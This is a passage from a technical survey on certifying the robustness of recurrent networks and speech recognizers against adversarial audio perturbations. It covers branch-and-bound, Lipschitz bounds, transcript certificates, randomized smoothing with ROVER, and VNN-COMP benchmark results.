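Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs to future work. Some LSTM invariants are easy to find. Every entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, and no entry of the cell state can grow by more than 1 per step. But these bounds hold for any weights, so they cannot distinguish a robust network from a fragile one.

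### Splitting the neurons that matter most

Another way to handle long sequences is to keep the unfolded network and use branch-and-bound, the range-splitting method behind GenBaB, where the bounds are loosest. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is a straight line and needs no approximation, but if the input can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the usual parallel bounding lines are $-lu/(u-l)$ apart.

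In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) explain their method with a network that runs for two steps. The numbers are invented for illustration. One neuron at step 1 has an input between −0.04 and 0.09, so its bounding lines are 0.028 apart. Another at step 2 has an input between −0.02 and 0.05, so its lines are 0.014 apart. The neuron at step 1 does more harm because its error is larger and also passes through the recurrence.

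The verifier therefore splits that neuron's range at zero and bounds the network's output separately for each half:

| Input of the neuron at step 1 | Score of the correct class | Score of the best rival | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 to 0.09 | at least 0.18 | at most 0.21 | no |
| 0 to 0.09 | at least 0.23 | at most 0.19 | yes |
| −0.04 to 0 | at least 0.27 | at most 0.17 | yes |

Both halves have a proof, so the verifier never has to split the neuron at step 2.

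Each split can double the number of cases, and 30 splits could produce a billion. Lin and Hong therefore choose which neurons to split using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the correct class's score. They keep the five highest-ranked neurons whose range includes zero, and split the earliest ones first to tighten the later bounds. No split makes sigmoid or tanh exactly straight, so in LSTMs they split at the point that leaves the smallest area between the bounding lines.

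To test the method, they increased the allowed perturbation in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could rescue the proof at that size. Both networks in the table classify images that they read in pieces:

| Network | Steps | Failed proofs that splitting rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN, 64 tanh units | 8 | 30 of 50 |
| | 12 | 15 of 50 |
| | 24 | 11 of 50 |
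| | 32 | 4 of 50 |
| LSTM, 32 units | 1 | 14 of 16 |
| | 2 | 23 of 34 |
| | 4 | 18 of 50 |
| | 7 | 8 of 50 |

A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error as the sequence gets longer. A rescue may also be a very small improvement, because it only shows that the certified size grew by at least one increment of 0.001. The longest LSTM sequence has seven steps, about half the length of a spoken digit.

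Exact methods can split every ReLU whose range includes zero. NNV, one of the tools that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, does this with star sets and supports recurrent networks. A star set consists of a centre $c$ and directions $v_i$, with linear limits on how far one may go in each direction:

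$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \ :\ P\alpha \le q \,\Big\}.$$

A matrix multiplication maps one star set exactly to another. A ReLU may split a star set into two, one for each sign of the input, so the number of sets again grows rapidly if the analysis is exact. NNV can instead enclose the result in a single larger star set, which is faster but brings back the approximation error.

### Limiting how much the output can change

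A Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a cruder guarantee that needs no separate proof for each recording. It limits how strongly a network can amplify any change to its input:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } \delta.$$

Suppose $L = 10$ and the correct class leads by 2 points. The difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 10 \times \|\delta\|_2$, so no perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.14 can change the answer.

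Multiplying the sizes of all the weight matrices gives a valid $L$, but usually a far too large one. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, treat the unfolded network as one problem. The slope of tanh is never below 0 or above 1. If the inputs to a tanh differ by $\Delta v$ and its outputs by $\Delta\phi$, it follows that

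$$\Delta\phi\,(\Delta v - \Delta\phi) \ge 0.$$

Each hidden unit has one such inequality at every step. Semidefinite programming, a method for optimising over matrices, then finds the smallest $L$ that a weighted combination of these inequalities can prove.

The networks in their experiments predict liquid levels in a simulated system of tanks. The proven bound was about 1% above the largest amplification a search found for short sequences, and about 30% above it for longer ones. The true constant lies between the search result and the proven bound, so the bounds are tight.

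The method would be much harder to apply to speech. For 150 steps with ten inputs and 32 hidden units, the matrix in the optimisation would have 6,332 rows. The bound also has to hold for every possible input, so a single steep region makes $L$ large. The logarithm in the spectral features gets arbitrarily steep as the energy approaches zero, so no finite $L$ exists for changes to the waveform unless the recognizer sets a minimum energy. The method therefore suits networks trained to be stable, such as Hamelbeck and Schiffer's, better than an existing recognizer.

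### What a certificate for a transcript could promise

For a classifier, robustness means that the label stays the same. For a transcript there are at least three reasonable promises:

- The text stays exactly the same.
- The word error rate stays below a limit.
- The recognizer never produces a certain phrase, such as "open the door".

The strongest guarantee is that the transcription will not change at all, but a single harmless spelling change violates it. A limit on the word error rate allows such changes but counts all words equally, so dropping "not" from "do not open the door" gives an error rate of only 20%. A guarantee that particular phrases will not appear in the transcription matches the danger from targeted attacks more closely, if the defender can list the dangerous phrases.

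For a CTC recognizer with greedy decoding, there is a simple way to prove that the text stays the same. Let $k_t$ be the top symbol in frame $t$ of the original recording, and let $z_{t,j}$ be the score of symbol $j$ in that frame. It is enough to prove that

$$z_{t,k_t}(x+\delta) - z_{t,j}(x+\delta) > 0 \quad \text{for every frame } t, \text{ every } j \neq k_t \text{ and every allowed } \delta.$$

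The alignment and the text then stay the same. Each comparison has the same form as PROVER's comparisons between words, but a transcription needs far more of them. A five-second recording has 250 frames at DeepSpeech's rate. With 28 symbols (26 letters, the space and the blank), each frame needs 27 comparisons, so the recording needs 6,750. The 35-word classifier needs 34.

The certificate is lost if even one comparison fails. If each comparison succeeded independently 99.9% of the time, all 34 would succeed for 97% of recordings, but all 6,750 would succeed for only about 0.1%. Real comparisons are not independent, and most are probably easy, but a sentence contains many boundaries between letters where two symbols have similar scores.

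The condition is stricter than necessary at those boundaries. The alignments `aab` and `abb` both reduce to "ab", so the middle frame may switch from a to b without changing the text, and it may also become a blank. If the verifier has fixed the first frame as a and the last as b, it only has to exclude the 25 other symbols from the middle frame. This removes only two comparisons, but they are the two most likely to fail.

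The same idea extends to the weaker promises. For each frame, a verifier can list the symbols it could not rule out as the top choice, then check every text these lists allow. Suppose the lists for three frames are {c}, {a, u} and {t}. The possible texts are "cat" and "cut", so the transcript may change, but it can't become "cab". The number of combinations grows quickly, but a table like the one for the CTC loss can merge those that have reached the same point in a forbidden phrase. If the check passes, the promise holds, but the check may fail even when the promise holds, because the lists may allow combinations that no single perturbation can produce.

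Beam search needs a different condition because it adds up the probabilities of many alignments. If a verifier could prove that the original text's probability stays above 0.5, or equivalently that its CTC loss stays below $\ln 2$, no other text could be more probable. This is a single condition instead of 6,750, but it is strict for a whole sentence. It also covers only the acoustic probabilities, so a language model could still change the ranking. Beam search might also discard the most probable text early on.

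Decoders such as Whisper's are harder still to verify, because each prediction depends on the tokens already written. If the verifier can prove that every original token still scores highest given the tokens before it, the transcript is fixed. But if two tokens are possible at some position, the verifier has to follow both continuations, and each may contain further uncertain positions. This branching, which CTC doesn't have, produces 1,024 transcripts from ten positions with two options each. Whisper also has about 50,000 possible tokens, so proving that an 18-token sentence and its end token can't change takes nearly a million comparisons.

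### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't need to look inside the network at all. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a new one, $g$, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = k\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

A perturbation that is small compared with the noise hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. Let $p$ be the probability of the winning answer on the original, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Whatever $f$ is, the probability of the same answer after the perturbation is at least

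$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to $\delta$. If the winning answer has a probability of 90%, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28. A perturbation of length $\sigma$ can lower the probability to 61%, and one of length $1.28\,\sigma$ to 50%, where another answer could catch up. If $p_A$ is the probability of the winner and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, the answer of $g$ cannot change within the radius

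$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Unlike PROVER's certificate, this one applies to the noisy vote $g$, not to the original network. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that the answer's true probability is above 99.3%, which gives a radius of about $2.46\,\sigma$.

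For a single word, this method can compete with the other proofs. Suppose a one-second command has 16,000 samples on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise has $\sigma = 0.01$. If the classifier gives all 1,000 noisy copies the same label, the certificate covers every perturbation that changes each sample by at most 6.4 units on the 16-bit scale. That is −74 dB for a recording at full range, a limit at which DeepPrism would certify few commands. But the example assumes a classifier that is almost never wrong despite noise with a typical size of 328 units. The limit per sample also shrinks for longer recordings, to 2.8 units at five seconds, because the radius applies to the whole perturbation.

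### Voting on noisy transcripts

The majority vote fails when the output is a sentence. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, report that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models. No transcript then has a majority, and estimating which is most probable would take thousands of runs.

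They solve this by voting on words with ROVER, which the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of different recognizers. ROVER lines up several transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. If the transcripts are "open the door", "open a door" and "often the door", a vote on whole sentences is a three-way tie, but ROVER returns "open the door".

The recognizer also has to cope with the noise that the defence adds. Olivier and Raj either filtered the noisy audio with a speech-enhancement method or trained the recognizer further on noisy speech. These are the word error rates on LibriSpeech recordings without any attack:

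| Recognizer and defence | No noise | $\sigma = 0.01$ | $\sigma = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, one transcript | 9.7% | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote over 100 transcripts | – | 27% | 69% |
| ROVER with 16 transcripts | – | 20% | 50% |
| Enhancement and ROVER | – | 14% | 26% |
| Training on noise and ROVER | – | 9% | 12% |

Most of the improvement comes from the training, which alone lowers the error rate at $\sigma = 0.02$ from 63% to 16%. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the trained recognizer with ROVER does slightly better than the undefended one does without noise. The defense requires running the recognizer 16 times for each recording.

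Olivier and Raj then attacked the system with full knowledge of the defence. The attacks averaged gradients over 16 noisy runs and treated the enhancement step as if it did nothing. To get even part of the target sentence into the best model's transcript, they needed perturbations ten times larger (20 dB louder) than without the defence. For untargeted attacks of equal loudness, the defence lowered the word error rate by 30% to 50%.

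These figures depend on the attacks, which handle the enhancement step with the same shortcut that made neural codecs look stronger than they were. The radius formula does not provide a guarantee for the final transcript, because ROVER assembles its output from many transcripts and the result need not match any of them. A perturbation can also change how the transcripts line up, so the word positions cannot be treated as separate classifiers, each with its own radius.

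The theorem does apply to yes-or-no questions about a single noisy transcript, such as whether it contains "open the door" or has a word error rate above 20%. Suppose the phrase appears in none of 1,000 noisy transcripts. With 99.9% confidence, its probability is then below 0.7%, and a perturbation of length $\sigma$ can raise it to at most 7%, which limits how often an attack can work but does not rule one out. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over a five-second recording changes each sample by about 1.2 units. Masked perturbations can easily exceed that length.

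### What current verifiers are tested on

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, gives a good idea of where the field puts its effort. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems in 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, accepts recurrent networks, as do two other entrants, PyRAT and NNV, but Ladner and colleagues do not list any of the 30 sets as recurrent.

Some of the problems involve sequences or language but avoid the difficulties of recurrence. In one set, convolutional networks with a fixed window predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time. Several tools solved all 62 of these problems. In another set, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small two-layer network uses the list to classify the sentence. The verifiers analyse only the two-layer network. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems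 in this set, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

The competition included a set of image classifiers that use attention. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, far fewer than Whisper. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, while a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. However, the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so this set is unlikely to expose false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

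The report gives no description or network type for four of the sets. One of them probably involves audio, because it shares its name with *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a model that uses sound and video to judge whether a speaker has finished talking. That model extends Pipecat's *Smart Turn v3.x*, which uses sound alone, and both process the audio with the encoder of the smallest Whisper model. Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, found counterexamples to all 50 properties in the set, and no tool proved any. Because the set has no description, it is unclear whether the counterexamples change the sound, the video or both.
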